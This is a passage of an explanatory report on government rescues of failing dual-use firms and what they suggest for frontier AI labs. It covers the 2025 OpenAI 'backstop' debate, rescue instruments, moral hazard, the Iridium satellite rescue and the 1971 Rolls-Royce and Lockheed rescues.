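# State rescue of commercially failing dual-use technology, and what it suggests for frontier AI

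## What a state rescue is and why it is discussed for AI

A state rescue is exceptional government support that keeps a firm or its essential capability alive when private funders will no longer pay. Governments have rescued makers of aero engines, satellites, vaccines, nuclear equipment and memory chips. These products are dual-use technologies, meaning they have military or security uses as well as civilian ones. Since late 2025, people in Washington have been arguing over whether a frontier AI lab, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, could one day be rescued too.

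### The "backstop" remark of November 2025

The argument dates from 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, chief financial officer of OpenAI, spoke at a Wall Street Journal conference about how to pay for the chips that the company's models need. Tom's Hardware quoted her as looking to "an ecosystem of banks, private equity" and perhaps governments, and as describing "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let the financing happen. In finance, a backstop is a promise to cover a loss if nobody else does. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* reports that when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar answered "Exactly". She then withdrew the word on LinkedIn, writing that it had "muddied the point" that industrial capacity needs both the private sector and government to play their part.

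In a podcast released the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the federal government "the insurer of last resort". Altman had recorded the interview on 17 October, before Friar spoke, and was answering a different question, but many people heard the two remarks as one request. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether Washington would end up insuring AI companies as it insures nuclear power plants. Altman replied that this is roughly what happens to anything "sufficiently huge", citing past financial crises. He said he neither expected nor wanted officials to write actual policies. Cowen thought the last-resort role was inevitable but worried that the government would become the insurer of *first* resort. He put its new shareholdings in Intel, lithium and rare earths somewhere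 between the two.

Altman was making a forecast, while Friar was making something closer to a request. The difference matters more for public relations than for lending, because a bank that expects the government to step in will charge less interest whether or not anyone has asked for help. A borrower with cheaper loans may then take risks it would otherwise avoid. Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes more risk because others will bear part of the loss.

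The White House responded the next day. "There will be no federal bailout for AI," wrote David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The Edge Singapore reported his reasoning that the US has at least five major frontier model companies and others would replace any that failed. Altman posted that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* quoted him as writing, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". He remained open to loan guarantees for building chip factories in the US, which he distinguished from guarantees for private data centres. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that unnamed officials said on 7 November that a backstop was not under consideration.

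Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argued that the comparison with banks is mistaken, since technology firms fail all the time and nobody treats them as too big to fail. Sacks's similar argument is good if one lab fails while the others stay healthy, but weaker if funding dries up for all of them at once. Later that November Sacks himself wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "We can't afford to go backwards". Some readers took this for a change of mind, and he repeated that he opposed any bailout, Asianet Newsable reported. The question has stayed open since. In 2026 OpenAI reportedly offered the government a stake in itself (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026), and in November the Revolving Door Project was still pressing Democrats to rule out a bailout in advance (*RDP Calls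 for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026).

### What counts as a rescue

The disagreement over an AI bailout is partly about what counts as one. Sacks said there would be no bailout of the AI industry. Seven months later, in June, West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that one was "arguably already underway". They can both be right if they mean different things by a bailout.

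In this report, a state rescue is government help that is given when a firm is in danger of failing and that goes beyond what a healthy firm could get. The government may support the capability and let the company itself fail. A House resolution from October 2026 comes close to this definition. In it, Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, asked Congress to refuse "additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies facing insolvency or financial collapse because of trouble in the AI market. Regulatory support counts because a government can keep a company going without spending anything, for instance by waiving a rule that the company cannot afford to meet.

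Four other kinds of state involvement can look much the same from outside:

- **Ordinary subsidy** is open to any firm that qualifies. The US tax credit for building chip factories is an example.
- **Routine procurement** is buying something the state needs from a seller that would survive without the sale, as when a ministry pays for office software.
- **A peacetime equity stake in a healthy firm** is an investment, or a bid for influence. The share in the chip designer Nvidia that Trump has talked about would be one.
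- **Wartime requisition** takes property because the state needs the use of it, whatever the owner's finances. Britain requisitioned the liner *Queen Elizabeth 2* as a troopship for the Falklands war in 1982 and gave it back afterwards.

OpenAI's requests show how easily people confuse the first of these with a rescue. Nine days before Friar spoke, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote to the White House science office asking the government to widen the chip-factory tax credit to cover AI servers and AI data centres. He separately asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity, giving as examples the suppliers of copper, aluminium, electrical steel, transformers and cables. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) posted on 18 November, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, interpreted this as a request for guarantees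 that could prop up OpenAI's own data centres. That is a fair reading of the tax credit, which would have gone to data centres directly. It stretches the passage on guarantees, though cheaper transformers would certainly have helped OpenAI as a buyer. None of it was a rescue, because no one was failing. Warren worried more that a company could entangle itself so deeply with government and the wider economy that it would be rescued when it did fail, and she asked the White House whether it had plans for any "explicit or implicit backstop". She had received no reply by late January 2026, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

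Subsidies deserve scrutiny for their own reasons. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) goes back to the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, which gave railroad companies land and 30-year low-interest loans. The government secured cheap rates for its own freight and passengers but none for the farmers along the line, and Congress did not create a regulator that could stop the railroads from overcharging those farmers until 1887. The government's best chance to set terms was before it handed over the land. In a rescue, it often has only days to settle terms before the firm might close.

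### Four instruments

Governments have mostly used four instruments, ranging from light involvement to complete control. Each can be assessed by who bears the loss if the firm fails anyway, who decides what the firm does, and who may inspect it.

A **loan guarantee** is a government promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. Suppose lenders think a firm has an 8 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, and expect to recover half their money if it does. They will lose 4 cents on each dollar on average, so they will charge at least 4 percentage points above the safe rate or refuse to lend. A full guarantee moves that expected loss from the lenders to the taxpayer. If the firm recovers, the government pays nothing, which is why guarantees look cheap when politicians announce them. Shareholders still lose their money first, and the managers stay in charge, within the limits the guaranteeing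 agency writes into the loan. The agency can usually ask for the accounts, but wider inspection, by a legislature's auditors for example, depends on whether the law behind the guarantee provides for it. The government's rank among the creditors also matters a great deal. The railroads borrowed from Washington and then issued private bonds against the same assets, so both the government and the bondholders had claims on the tracks.

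A **main-customer contract** is a government purchase large enough to decide whether the seller survives. It is otherwise the same as routine procurement, so outsiders may find the two hard to tell apart. The firm pays for cost overruns under a fixed-price contract, while taxpayers pay for them under a contract that reimburses costs. Managers keep their formal authority, but a customer that accounts for most of a firm's income has a large say in what the firm makes and which other buyers it can serve. The buying agency's auditors can see the firm's costs, but few other people can see anything when the work is classified.

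An **equity stake** is part ownership through shares, with or without votes. A state that holds shares is repaid only after every lender and can lose everything it put in, but unlike a guarantor it also gains if the firm recovers. The size of the stake may not show how much influence the state has. In 2025 the US government took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, plus warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price. Intel was in trouble but not insolvent, so the deal falls between a rescue and an investment. Primack's *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (2026) describes papers prepared for Intel's board, which emerged from an unsealed shareholder lawsuit. According to these papers, a Commerce Department lawyer told the company's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the finance chief heard that "rejection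 will have consequences". The papers give only Intel's side of the conversations, and the full notes of the meetings remain sealed. If they are accurate, the government's power over the board came from the grants it had promised under the CHIPS Act, a subsidy law for chip factories, and had little to do with votes. An equity stake also gives the state weak powers of inspection, because an ordinary shareholder sees little beyond the published accounts unless the deal adds a board seat or special rights. The state may also end up regulating a company whose share price it wants to see rise, a conflict that critics raise in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

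**Nationalisation** transfers the firm, or its essential assets, into state ownership. The taxpayer then bears all the losses, and the old shareholders get whatever compensation the law or negotiation provides. Ministers appoint the managers and can overrule them, although many governments have put a board in between to limit political interference. In principle, this instrument opens a firm to the most inspection because public auditors and legislators can demand answers from a public body, but the actual level of inspection depends on how much of the work the government classifies.

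The instruments are ordered by the degree of state involvement, not by cost, since a guarantee on a very large loan can cost far more than buying a small firm outright. Governments also combine instruments, or move to the next when the first fails.

### What happens without a rescue

The alternative to a rescue is insolvency, which means a firm cannot pay its debts. A firm can lose money for years without becoming insolvent if investors keep funding it. Investors kept funding OpenAI, for example, while it lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to the figures in Warren's letter.

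Once a US firm files for bankruptcy, the court stops its creditors from seizing assets. In a reorganisation, the managers usually stay on and propose a plan under which lenders accept less than they are owed or swap their loans for shares. American Airlines kept flying during its reorganisation from 2011 to 2013. The firm can also sell the whole business to a new owner, who takes it free of most of the old debts. If neither route works, a trustee sells the assets separately. In the older British procedure of receivership, a lender with a claim on the firm's assets could appoint a receiver, who ran or sold the business until that lender was repaid. In all these procedures, lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first and shareholders last, so the owners can lose everything while the engineers continue the same work.

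Manríquez (2026), in *'Let Them Fail'*, summed up the position of the October resolution's backers as sending failing AI companies to bankruptcy court and giving the safety net to workers. For a government that cares about a technology, the problem with bankruptcy is often who buys the company rather than whether it closes. A123 Systems, an American battery maker with federal grant money and military customers, went bankrupt in October 2012, and the American arm of the Chinese car-parts group Wanxiang won most of it at auction. US officials allowed the sale, and a small American company bought the military part separately. The technology survived, but much of it passed into Chinese ownership. Bankruptcy also takes time, and skilled people can leave in the meantime. A government can also combine a rescue with bankruptcy. In 2009, the US Treasury financed General Motors through a court-supervised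 sale and came out owning most of the new company.

### Four effects, and what cases can show about them

Besides changing the firm's finances, a rescue affects civilian oversight, which is the power of legislatures, auditors, courts and independent regulators to see and correct what the firm and its state sponsor do. Secrecy may grow as the firm relies more on military or intelligence agencies for income. Safety culture, the shared habits by which an organisation notices, reports and acts on hazards even when this takes extra money or time, may improve with steadier funding or decay under a sponsor that puts output first. Other countries also react by rescuing their own firms, imposing tariffs, or buying up what the rescued firm's rivals leave behind.

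Histories of particular rescues can show how such effects come about. When letters, minutes and testimony survive, a historian can follow a decision from one official to the next and see, for example, that an agency withheld a document because a contract allowed it to. The Intel papers are evidence of this kind. If they are accurate, they show that an official can use a promised grant to put pressure on a board, but not how many of the government's other 40 shareholdings came about in the same way.

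Estimating how often failing dual-use firms are rescued, and how often those rescues go badly or cost a lot, would require a full list of such firms, including those that no government helped. Nobody has such a list. The famous cases are known because a rescue happened, and often because it went badly or cost a lot, so a count based on them would overestimate both rates. It is also hard to separate a rescue's effects from those of the trouble that led to it. A firm that has been short of cash for five years has probably already cut its maintenance and lost its best inspectors, so a poor safety record after the rescue may be due more to those years than to the new sponsor. Comparing the same plant before and after the rescue helps, as does comparing two firms in one industry that were treated differently. A single well-documented case can also disprove a general claim, such as that state money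 always brings closer public scrutiny. However, the most secretive rescues leave the fewest records, so the evidence is weakest on secrecy, one of the effects that matter here.

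## When a failing firm is judged too important to lose

Officials who want to save a failing firm rarely claim that it is a good business. They claim that the country cannot do without something it makes. Written out, their argument has four premises:

1. The state needs the capability.
2. No substitute will be ready in time.
3. Ordinary insolvency would destroy the capability.
4. A rescue costs less than losing the capability would.

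A state has reason to rescue a failing firm only if it needs the product, cannot buy something similar, and cannot leave a bankruptcy court to find a new owner. Even then, it should accept the loss if the rescue would cost more.

### Objections to the premises

The agency that uses a product and the firm that sells it usually know most about whether the state needs it, and both gain if the answer is yes. An agency has little reason to distinguish useful products from essential ones when someone else's budget will pay. A better test of need is whether the agency would give up something of its own to keep the product.

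Whether a substitute exists depends on how narrowly officials describe the capability, since a detailed enough description makes almost anything unique. An expected rescue can also discourage substitutes, because rivals have less reason to develop them if they think the government will preserve the existing capability.

A technology often survives bankruptcy under new owners, as A123's batteries did. The claim that insolvency would destroy it is more plausible when the staff will quickly find other jobs, or when the equipment is expensive to keep running while the court looks for a buyer.

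The announced price of a rescue usually leaves out promises to pay if something goes wrong. It also leaves out the effect on other firms, which may take more risks after seeing a rescue. Economists have studied this effect the most, and it is the hardest to measure.

### Iridium's bankruptcy and rescue

Iridium, a satellite-telephone company that the US government helped to rescue in December 2000, is a good case for testing these premises because it was unusually clear what would happen without a rescue. The operator had a plan to burn up the satellites.

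Iridium came out of a military business. As the Cold War was ending, Durrell Hillis, a manager at the electronics firm Motorola, had to find commercial work for a space group that depended on government contracts, according to Harvard Business School's *The Rise and Fall of Iridium*. One of the engineers who conceived the satellite network had worked on secure links for a military satellite system. The network had 66 satellites in low orbit that passed calls to one another, so a caller in mid-ocean or at the South Pole needed no ground station nearby. Most accounts put the cost at about $5 billion, though the Los Angeles Times (2000) gave $7 billion.

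Iridium began service in November 1998. The phone was the size of a brick and cost about $3,000, and calls cost several dollars a minute. Motorola's engineers had settled on the plan twelve years earlier, for business travellers who wanted to call home from Paris or London, but by 1998 those travellers could use ordinary mobile phones. Iridium had 55,000 customers by the summer of 1999, according to an NYU Stern teaching case, too few to cover even the interest on its debt. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium*, it needed a million to break even. It filed for bankruptcy in August 1999.

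More than 30 prospective buyers looked at Iridium's satellite network and backed away, a Motorola spokesman told Computerworld. The mobile-phone entrepreneur Craig McCaw came close to paying $600 million in early 2000 and then withdrew. Iridium ended commercial service on 17 March, and that month the bankruptcy court allowed the satellites to be taken out of orbit, The Register (2000) reported. A New York investment house offered $50 million in June, but no sale followed. In August, Motorola, which ran the satellites and had received no payment since March, told the court it would start destroying them. It expected the work to take eight or nine months and cost up to $50 million.

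The eventual buyer was a group led by Dan Colussy, a retired president of Pan American World Airways who had owned a small stake in the old company. The group offered $25 million, about half a cent for each dollar spent on the network. (FlightGlobal reported a price of $6.5 million, possibly the cash part alone.) The court conditionally approved the sale on 22 November. The new owners said a Pentagon contract was a "precondition" of final approval, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon Moves to Keep Iridium Satellites Aloft* (2000).

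The Pentagon awarded the contract on 6 December, agreeing to pay $72 million for 24 months of unlimited airtime for 20,000 government users (Department of Defense, 2000). It could extend the deal to December 2007, for a total of $252 million. Without this main-customer contract, there would have been no sale.

The government also had to deal with the danger of falling debris. Motorola feared lawsuits if a satellite hit something after it had handed over control, and a $3 billion policy that Colussy obtained from Lloyd's of London did not satisfy it. The agreement that solved the problem, Law Insider's *Indemnification Contract*, records that Motorola had insurance for destroying the satellites immediately but would lose that cover if it transferred them. Destroying the network was therefore safer for Motorola, which made its threat to do so believable. The government agreed to cover, with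 no upper limit, Motorola's losses from any contact with the satellites beyond what insurance or Boeing, the new operator, would pay. Officials relied on a law that lets the government take on unusually hazardous risks for its contractors, and the decision went up to the defense secretary, William Cohen.

The government got strong powers in return. It could order the new company and Boeing to destroy the satellites immediately, at no public expense, if the company went bankrupt again, let its insurance lapse, sold a major part of the network or replaced Boeing. After eight and a half years, it could give that order without any reason. Its right to inspect was much narrower. The Comptroller General, Congress's chief auditor, could examine records of costs claimed under the indemnity, and the parties agreed that this was the government's only audit power under that contract.

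### Did the premises hold?

The Pentagon had real uses for the network. It said the Navy needed more than twice its existing mobile satellite capacity, and it listed special forces, combat rescue and polar operations as other uses. But it was mostly paying for use it expected later. At the time it owned only about 1,600 Iridium phones, and the State Department owned another 2,000. The contract cost $3 million a month, which was $150 for each of 20,000 users, or $1,875 for each phone the Pentagon already had.

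American troops did later rely on the phones in Iraq and Afghanistan, and in January 2003 the Pentagon exercised its first renewal option, according to SpaceDaily's *Us Defense Department Renews Contract With Iridium* (2003). An earlier annual report from Iridium describes a contract worth $400 million over the five years to October 2018. The rate under the next contract had reached $110.5 million a year, three times the original $36 million, according to Iridium's *Form 10-K* (2026). This is good evidence that the military valued the service, but weaker evidence that it needed the service in 2000, because the rescue probably created part of the need that later seemed to justify it. Unlimited airtime at a flat price encourages people to use the phones, and each year of use makes them harder to give up.

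The Pentagon was right that Iridium had no substitute, but only for phones that had to work anywhere on Earth. According to the Clinton Library, Iridium was the only low-orbit system with complete global coverage. Globalstar also sold satellite phones, but its satellites could not pass calls to one another, so a caller had to be within reach of a ground station. No other system matched Iridium at the poles, in mid-ocean or in a war zone without ground stations, and Iridium was adding a device for encrypted calls. Building an equivalent would have taken years, even though Iridium's launches took only about twelve months once the satellites were ready.

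The premise about insolvency was true for reasons that do not apply to most firms. Keeping the satellites up cost several million dollars a month, and the operator faced a liability that it could escape by destroying them, whereas an idle factory has neither problem. Globalstar went bankrupt too, and a private investment company bought it for $43 million.

Bankruptcy fixed most of what was wrong with Iridium. It removed the interest on about $5 billion of debt, which had been 40 per cent of the company's costs. Colussy then replaced Motorola, which had charged $45 million a month to run the satellites, with Boeing, which charged $3.5 million. He rehired 200 of the 600 staff who had lost their jobs, and reopened only one of the 18 ground stations besides the Pentagon's own in Hawaii. The new company had 8 per cent of the old one's costs and needed 60,000 customers instead of a million. The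 government provided two things the court could not, an assured customer and a guarantor for the debris risk.

The $72 million contract should be compared with what the military would have lost by going without the satellites, or would have paid for an alternative. The $5 billion spent on the network is irrelevant because it was gone whether or not the satellites stayed up. In its announcement, the Pentagon gave neither the likely loss nor the price of an alternative, and said only that the new bulk rate was substantially cheaper than before. The debris promise added a small chance of a very large bill, but officials also wanted to avoid the "widespread anxiety" that falling satellites might cause. On balance the rescue looks cheap, mainly because the military went on to use the service heavily.

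Iridium recovered. In 2025 it had revenue of $871.7 million and about 2.5 million subscribers, and the US government was still its largest customer, providing 29 per cent of the revenue. In June 2026 the launch company Rocket Lab agreed to buy it for $8 billion (Dinner, 2026, *'The start of a new era'*). Iridium's shareholders approved the sale on 24 September with about 99.6 per cent of the votes cast, but regulators still had to clear it and Rocket Lab still had to complete the financing (Nordqvist, 2026, *Iridium shareholders approve Rocket Lab takeover*). The government took no shares in Iridium in 2000, so it has no part in the rise in its value. Not all of that rise is due to the rescue, though, since the company has replaced its original satellites.

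The original investors did badly. In 2001 a committee of unsecured creditors, the lenders and suppliers without a claim on particular assets, sued Motorola to recover the roughly $3.45 billion that Iridium had paid it to launch the system. The American Lawyer (2007) notes that the new company was not part of the case. A bankruptcy judge ruled for Motorola in 2007. The rescue gave the old Iridium's funders no reason to expect the Pentagon to cover their losses. This matters because the least visible harm of a rescue is that it can encourage investors to count on a bailout.

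### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed around 1980 that the state often covered the losses of firms in socialist economies, so they paid little attention to whether they made a profit. He called this a soft budget constraint. A firm has one when it expects someone else to cover its losses, and that expectation changes how it behaves beforehand. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) extended the idea to market economies and sorted its causes and consequences. Because the effect comes from the expectation, a rescue that nobody foresaw cannot have made the rescued firm careless, though it may make the next firm careless.

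Moral hazard is the main way in which a soft budget constraint does harm. Suppose a firm is considering a project that gains 300 with probability 0.4 and loses 200 otherwise. Its average value is

0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 200 = 120 − 120 = 0,

so a careful firm would not mind whether it went ahead. Now suppose the firm expects the state to cover the whole loss half of the time. The loss it expects to bear itself falls from 120 to 60, and the project is worth 120 − 60 = +60 to the firm. The project itself is no better. Taxpayers lose 60 on average, exactly what the firm gains.

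A likely rescue moves money from taxpayers to shareholders, and it also makes bad projects attractive to the firm. A second project with the same gain and loss but only a 0.3 chance of success loses 50 on average, so a firm that expected no rescue would turn it down. If the firm expects to be rescued in half of failures, the project is worth 20 to it on average.

| Chance of a full rescue after a loss | Value to the firm of the project with a 0.4 chance | Value to the firm of the project with a 0.3 chance | Average cost to taxpayers, 0.4 project | Average cost to taxpayers, 0.3 project |
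|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | +60 | +20 | 60 | 70 |
| Certain | +120 | +90 | 120 | 140 |

The firm will want to take the project with a 0.3 chance once it thinks the chance of a rescue is above about 36 per cent, even without a written guarantee.

### Why a promise never to rescue may fail

A government could try to discourage such gambles by announcing that it will not rescue anyone, but a firm may not believe it. Suppose the project has failed, the firm will close unless someone covers its loss of 200, and the state would lose 500 if the capability disappeared. Paying the 200 leaves the state 300 better off than letting the firm close. Refusing can no longer deter this firm's gamble, which has already failed, so the state pays. A firm that can work this out in advance will treat the rescue as certain and value the project at +120, whatever ministers have said.

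*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a funder can keep funding a failing project without being corrupt or weak, even if it is a bank that cares only about profit. In the paper's model, a good project needs one unit of money and finishes in one period, while a poor one needs a second unit and a second period. The bank cannot tell them apart at the start. Suppose a finished poor project pays back 1.5. After the first period the bank has spent 1 and would recover nothing by stopping. Spending another 1 returns 1.5 and cuts its total loss from 1 to 0.5, so it continues. People with poor projects want funding as long as they expect to finish, and they know the bank will continue, so they apply. The bank would do better if it could commit in advance to refusing the second unit, because those people would then not apply.

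Dewatripont and Maskin found that splitting the money among several lenders can commit them to stop funding poor projects. If the first bank has only one unit of capital, it must bring in another lender for the second period and give up part of the return. It then has less reason to supervise the project closely, which lowers the expected return. If that return falls from 1.5 to 0.9, nobody will invest another 1. The threat to stop becomes believable, so people with poor projects don't seek funding. However, dispersed lenders also cut off projects that are slow but very profitable, so the economy favours quick returns.

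Unlike a crowd of small lenders, a national government has a large budget and can always vote itself more money. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that a single funder is more likely to continue failed projects when it pursues the welfare of society instead of profit. A government that counts jobs and military capability among its returns will find more failed projects worth continuing than a bank would.

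The promise not to rescue can still be credible, because officials may care about how other firms respond. If a rescue would tempt seven others to each take on a project that destroys 50, it would cause 350 in damage to save 300, and refusing would be better. Refusing is hard, though, because the 300 is visible this week, while the 350 will arrive over years, probably under another government.

A promise not to rescue a firm is also more believable if the state would lose less from the firm's failure. If there were a 70 per cent chance that a buyer in bankruptcy would keep the capability going, the state's expected loss would fall from 500 to 150. That is less than the 200 that a rescue costs, so the state would want to keep its promise. The best way to make a refusal believable is therefore probably to prepare for the failure by identifying possible buyers for the assets and having other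 suppliers ready. David Sacks made this kind of argument in November 2025 when he said that other AI companies would replace any that failed, though it is debatable how well rival labs could substitute for one another. A resolution like the one Casar introduced in October 2026 does less, because it doesn't reduce the loss from a failure and a later Congress can vote the other way.

### Rescues that do not reward the gamble

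If the state is going to pay anyway, it can try to make sure that the people who took the gamble do not benefit.

One way is to wipe out the shareholders. In the example, the state spends 200 to keep the capability, but the owners still lose their 200, so the project is again worth 0 to them. Iridium comes close to this, since the old owners lost nearly everything and the Pentagon dealt with their successors. Wiping out shareholders works less well when they have little money in the firm. If they put in only 50 and borrowed the other 150, the project is worth 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 50 = +90 to them before interest, even though they lose their whole stake if it fails. Lenders would normally charge enough interest to cancel that advantage, but they won't if they expect the state to repay them, so a rescue has to leave them with losses too. It also has to address managers, who may keep their salaries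 and reputations even when the owners have lost everything.

A government can also rescue only the essential part of a firm, as Britain did in 1971 when it bought the aero-engine business of the bankrupt Rolls-Royce and left the car business to the receiver. This lowers the price and makes clear to owners that the rest of the firm has no protection, but it requires a firm that can be split. A firm that expects this kind of rescue has a reason to make splitting difficult, by putting essential and ordinary work in the same buildings, on the same computers or under the same debts. Iridium was easy to cut down because its essential part was a set of satellites and a control room, so Colussy could close offices without affecting the satellites.

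The state can also charge for protection, as the US government did when it collected fees for guaranteeing loans to the aircraft maker Lockheed in the 1970s. If a firm expects a rescue half of the time, a fee of 60 takes away exactly what the rescue adds to the project with a 0.4 chance. The fee has to reflect the risk, because a firm that has paid a flat fee pays nothing more if it switches to a riskier project, and may gain by switching. If the government collects the fee only after a rescue, the firms that recover pay it, while those that fail anyway pay little or nothing. Collecting the fee in advance avoids this, but the government then has to admit that it might rescue the firm.

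## Civilian oversight after a rescue: Rolls-Royce and Lockheed

In 1971 Britain rescued Rolls-Royce and the United States rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed, and each rescue depended on the other. Rolls-Royce had gone bankrupt while developing the RB211, a jet engine for Lockheed's new airliner, the TriStar. Lockheed had ordered no other engine for the plane and could not raise the money to finish building it. The British government bought Rolls-Royce's engine business, and the US government promised to repay Lockheed's banks if Lockheed could not. Because the two governments supported the same aircraft in the same year, one through ownership and the other through a guarantee, comparing the rescues is a good test of how each method affects what legislators, auditors and courts can find out about a firm.

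### One airliner and two failing firms

The British state was already paying for part of the RB211. In October 1969 the Labour government agreed to provide £47 million, 70 per cent of the expected cost of launching the engine. Within a year Rolls-Royce's estimate of that cost rose from £65 million to £135 million, a minister told MPs (Hansard, *House Of Commons*, 1971). The new Conservative government offered another £42 million and the banks £18 million, on condition that independent accountants checked the figures. Before the accountants had finished, Rolls-Royce's chairman, Lord Cole, warned officials that the company could not deliver the programme.

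On 4 February 1971 Rolls-Royce's directors asked for a receiver. Frederick Corfield, the minister of aviation supply, told the Commons that day that each engine would cost £110,000 more than Lockheed had agreed to pay (Hansard, 1971). Two weeks earlier he had confirmed that the state was funding the engine without being a party to the contract with Lockheed, which an MP suggested was extraordinary (Hansard, 1971). Ministers therefore had no formal say over its penalty clauses.

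Lockheed was also in trouble. By August 1971 the TriStar had tied up $652.4 million, almost 70 per cent of the company's current assets (those it expected to turn into cash within about a year). Lockheed had already borrowed $400 million from 24 banks and was arranging to borrow more when Rolls-Royce failed. The banks then refused to lend more without a government guarantee, according to *Implementation Of Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*, a December 1972 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

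Each government wanted the other to commit itself. The RB211 engine had no significant market besides Lockheed's TriStar, so Britain would have wasted its money if Lockheed had dropped the plane. In March the US Treasury secretary, John Connally, reportedly refused a British request for a promise to repay Britain's spending if that happened (New Zealand Press Association, *Rolls-Royce Request*). In April the prime minister, Edward Heath, told the Commons that it was "essential to have guarantees about the future of the aircraft" (Hansard, 1971). By 10 May the two sides had found a way round Connally's refusal. Britain would finance the engine under a new contract if it could be sure that the TriStar would continue, Corfield explained (Hansard, 1971). The Nixon administration would ask Congress to guarantee up to $250 million of new loans to Lockheed. The American loan agreement in turn required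 adequate British support for the engine.

This arrangement limited what either legislature could decide. A vote in Congress against the guarantee was also a vote to end a British programme, and MPs who disliked the engine's cost could not reopen terms that depended on Washington. The House of Representatives passed the guarantee by 192 votes to 189 and the Senate by 49 to 48. Heath and President Nixon had discussed the matter by phone on 3 February, the day before the collapse. When an MP asked what they had said, Heath replied that "the details are confidential" (Hansard, 1971).

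### What Britain bought and what it left behind

Corfield announced that the state would buy whatever it needed from the aero-engine, marine and industrial gas turbine divisions. He wanted to protect national defence, joint projects with other countries, and the air forces and airlines that used Rolls-Royce engines. The car business and the diesel-engine works at Shrewsbury stayed with the receiver, who was free to sell them.

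Corfield's defence case was that without spares, repairs and the engines still being built, many military aircraft would be late or unable to fly, including the Harrier, the Phantom and the Anglo-French Jaguar. He had considered leaving the business to private buyers, but he could not be sure that anyone would bid at once for everything the forces needed. A receiver, who has a duty to save money, might also have stopped work and dispersed the assets.

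That argument is convincing for the engines already in service but hardly applies to the RB211, a civil airliner engine that the new state company went on to develop. According to Hansard (1974), a government White Paper put the cost of supporting the first version at £170 million in January 1972, and the estimate had fallen to £142 million by July 1974. Ministers justified buying the company mainly on defence grounds, then used it for a commercial project that they had to justify on other grounds. In the Lords, Viscount Watkinson, a former aviation minister, supported the purchase but wanted the RB211 saved only if that made sense for Britain's aerospace industry, and not for Lockheed's sake, according to Hansard's *Rolls-Royce (Purchase) Bill*.

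The state bought assets from Rolls-Royce but left the debts with the company. Lockheed could therefore claim for its broken contract against the bankrupt company but not against the British government. Corfield said that nationalising the whole firm earlier would have exposed the state to penalties nobody could calculate. The arrangement also hurt people with less bargaining power than Lockheed. One MP counted 112 subcontractors in serious difficulty. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1971) records Phillip Whitehead, who represented part of Derby, the company's home town, saying that some were owed for three or four months of deliveries. Employees' uninsured claims for industrial injuries ranked alongside those of the unsecured creditors.

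When MPs asked about the subcontractors on 10 February, Corfield said this was a matter for the receiver, according to Hansard (1971). He repeated the point the next day while MPs shouted at him. The receiver decided what happened to the suppliers, but his duty was to the lenders. So for several weeks MPs could not hold the receiver to account, although the state was about to buy the business that needed those suppliers.

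### A law in thirteen days

Corfield presented the bill on 8 February (Hansard, 1971). The Commons took all its stages on 11 February, and on 15 February the government asked the Lords to suspend a standing order so that they could also take all stages in one day (Hansard, 1971). The bill became law on 17 February. Corfield said he could not list the assets because working out exactly what the state needed would take a long study, and a hurried list might leave out something essential. An MP asked whether the House was writing a blank cheque. Corfield promised to report what he had bought, at least at the end.

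The table compares the UK's *Rolls-Royce (Purchase) Act 1971* with the U.S. *Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*, which President Nixon signed on 9 August 1971.

| | Britain's purchase law | America's guarantee law |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 13 days from the company's collapse | About three months from the administration's announcement |
| Length | Two sections | Thirteen sections |
| Limit on the money | None, though the Treasury had to approve spending | $250 million outstanding at any time |
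| What it allowed | Buying and running any part of Rolls-Royce or its subsidiaries | Guaranteeing loans to any major firm that met certain tests |
| Audit of the firm | No special provision | A detailed GAO audit of the borrower's books |
| Reports to the legislature | No special provision | Yearly reports from the guarantee board, separate reports from GAO |
| End date | None | No new guarantees after 1973 |

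The British law was written in a weekend and has the faults one would expect. Parliament had reason to hurry, because airlines and air forces could have started looking for other suppliers, but it gave up its best chance to set conditions. It also had no direct say over the price. Under an agreement that Corfield announced in March, the receiver and the government would negotiate a fair price, and an expert assessor would make a binding decision if they disagreed (Hansard, 1971).

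### What Parliament could find out

The government registered the new company, Rolls-Royce (1971) Ltd, on 23 February. Lord Cole, who had chaired the old company in its last months, became its chairman, according to Hansard's *Rolls-Royce Limited* (1971). Corfield warned MPs that the company's relations with ministers and Parliament would differ from those of a public corporation, like the one that ran the coal mines, because it was a limited company. He promised to put its articles of association, annual reports and accounts in the Commons library. He also promised to show the company's funding separately in his department's spending estimates, where the Public Accounts Committee and the Select Committee on Expenditure could examine it.

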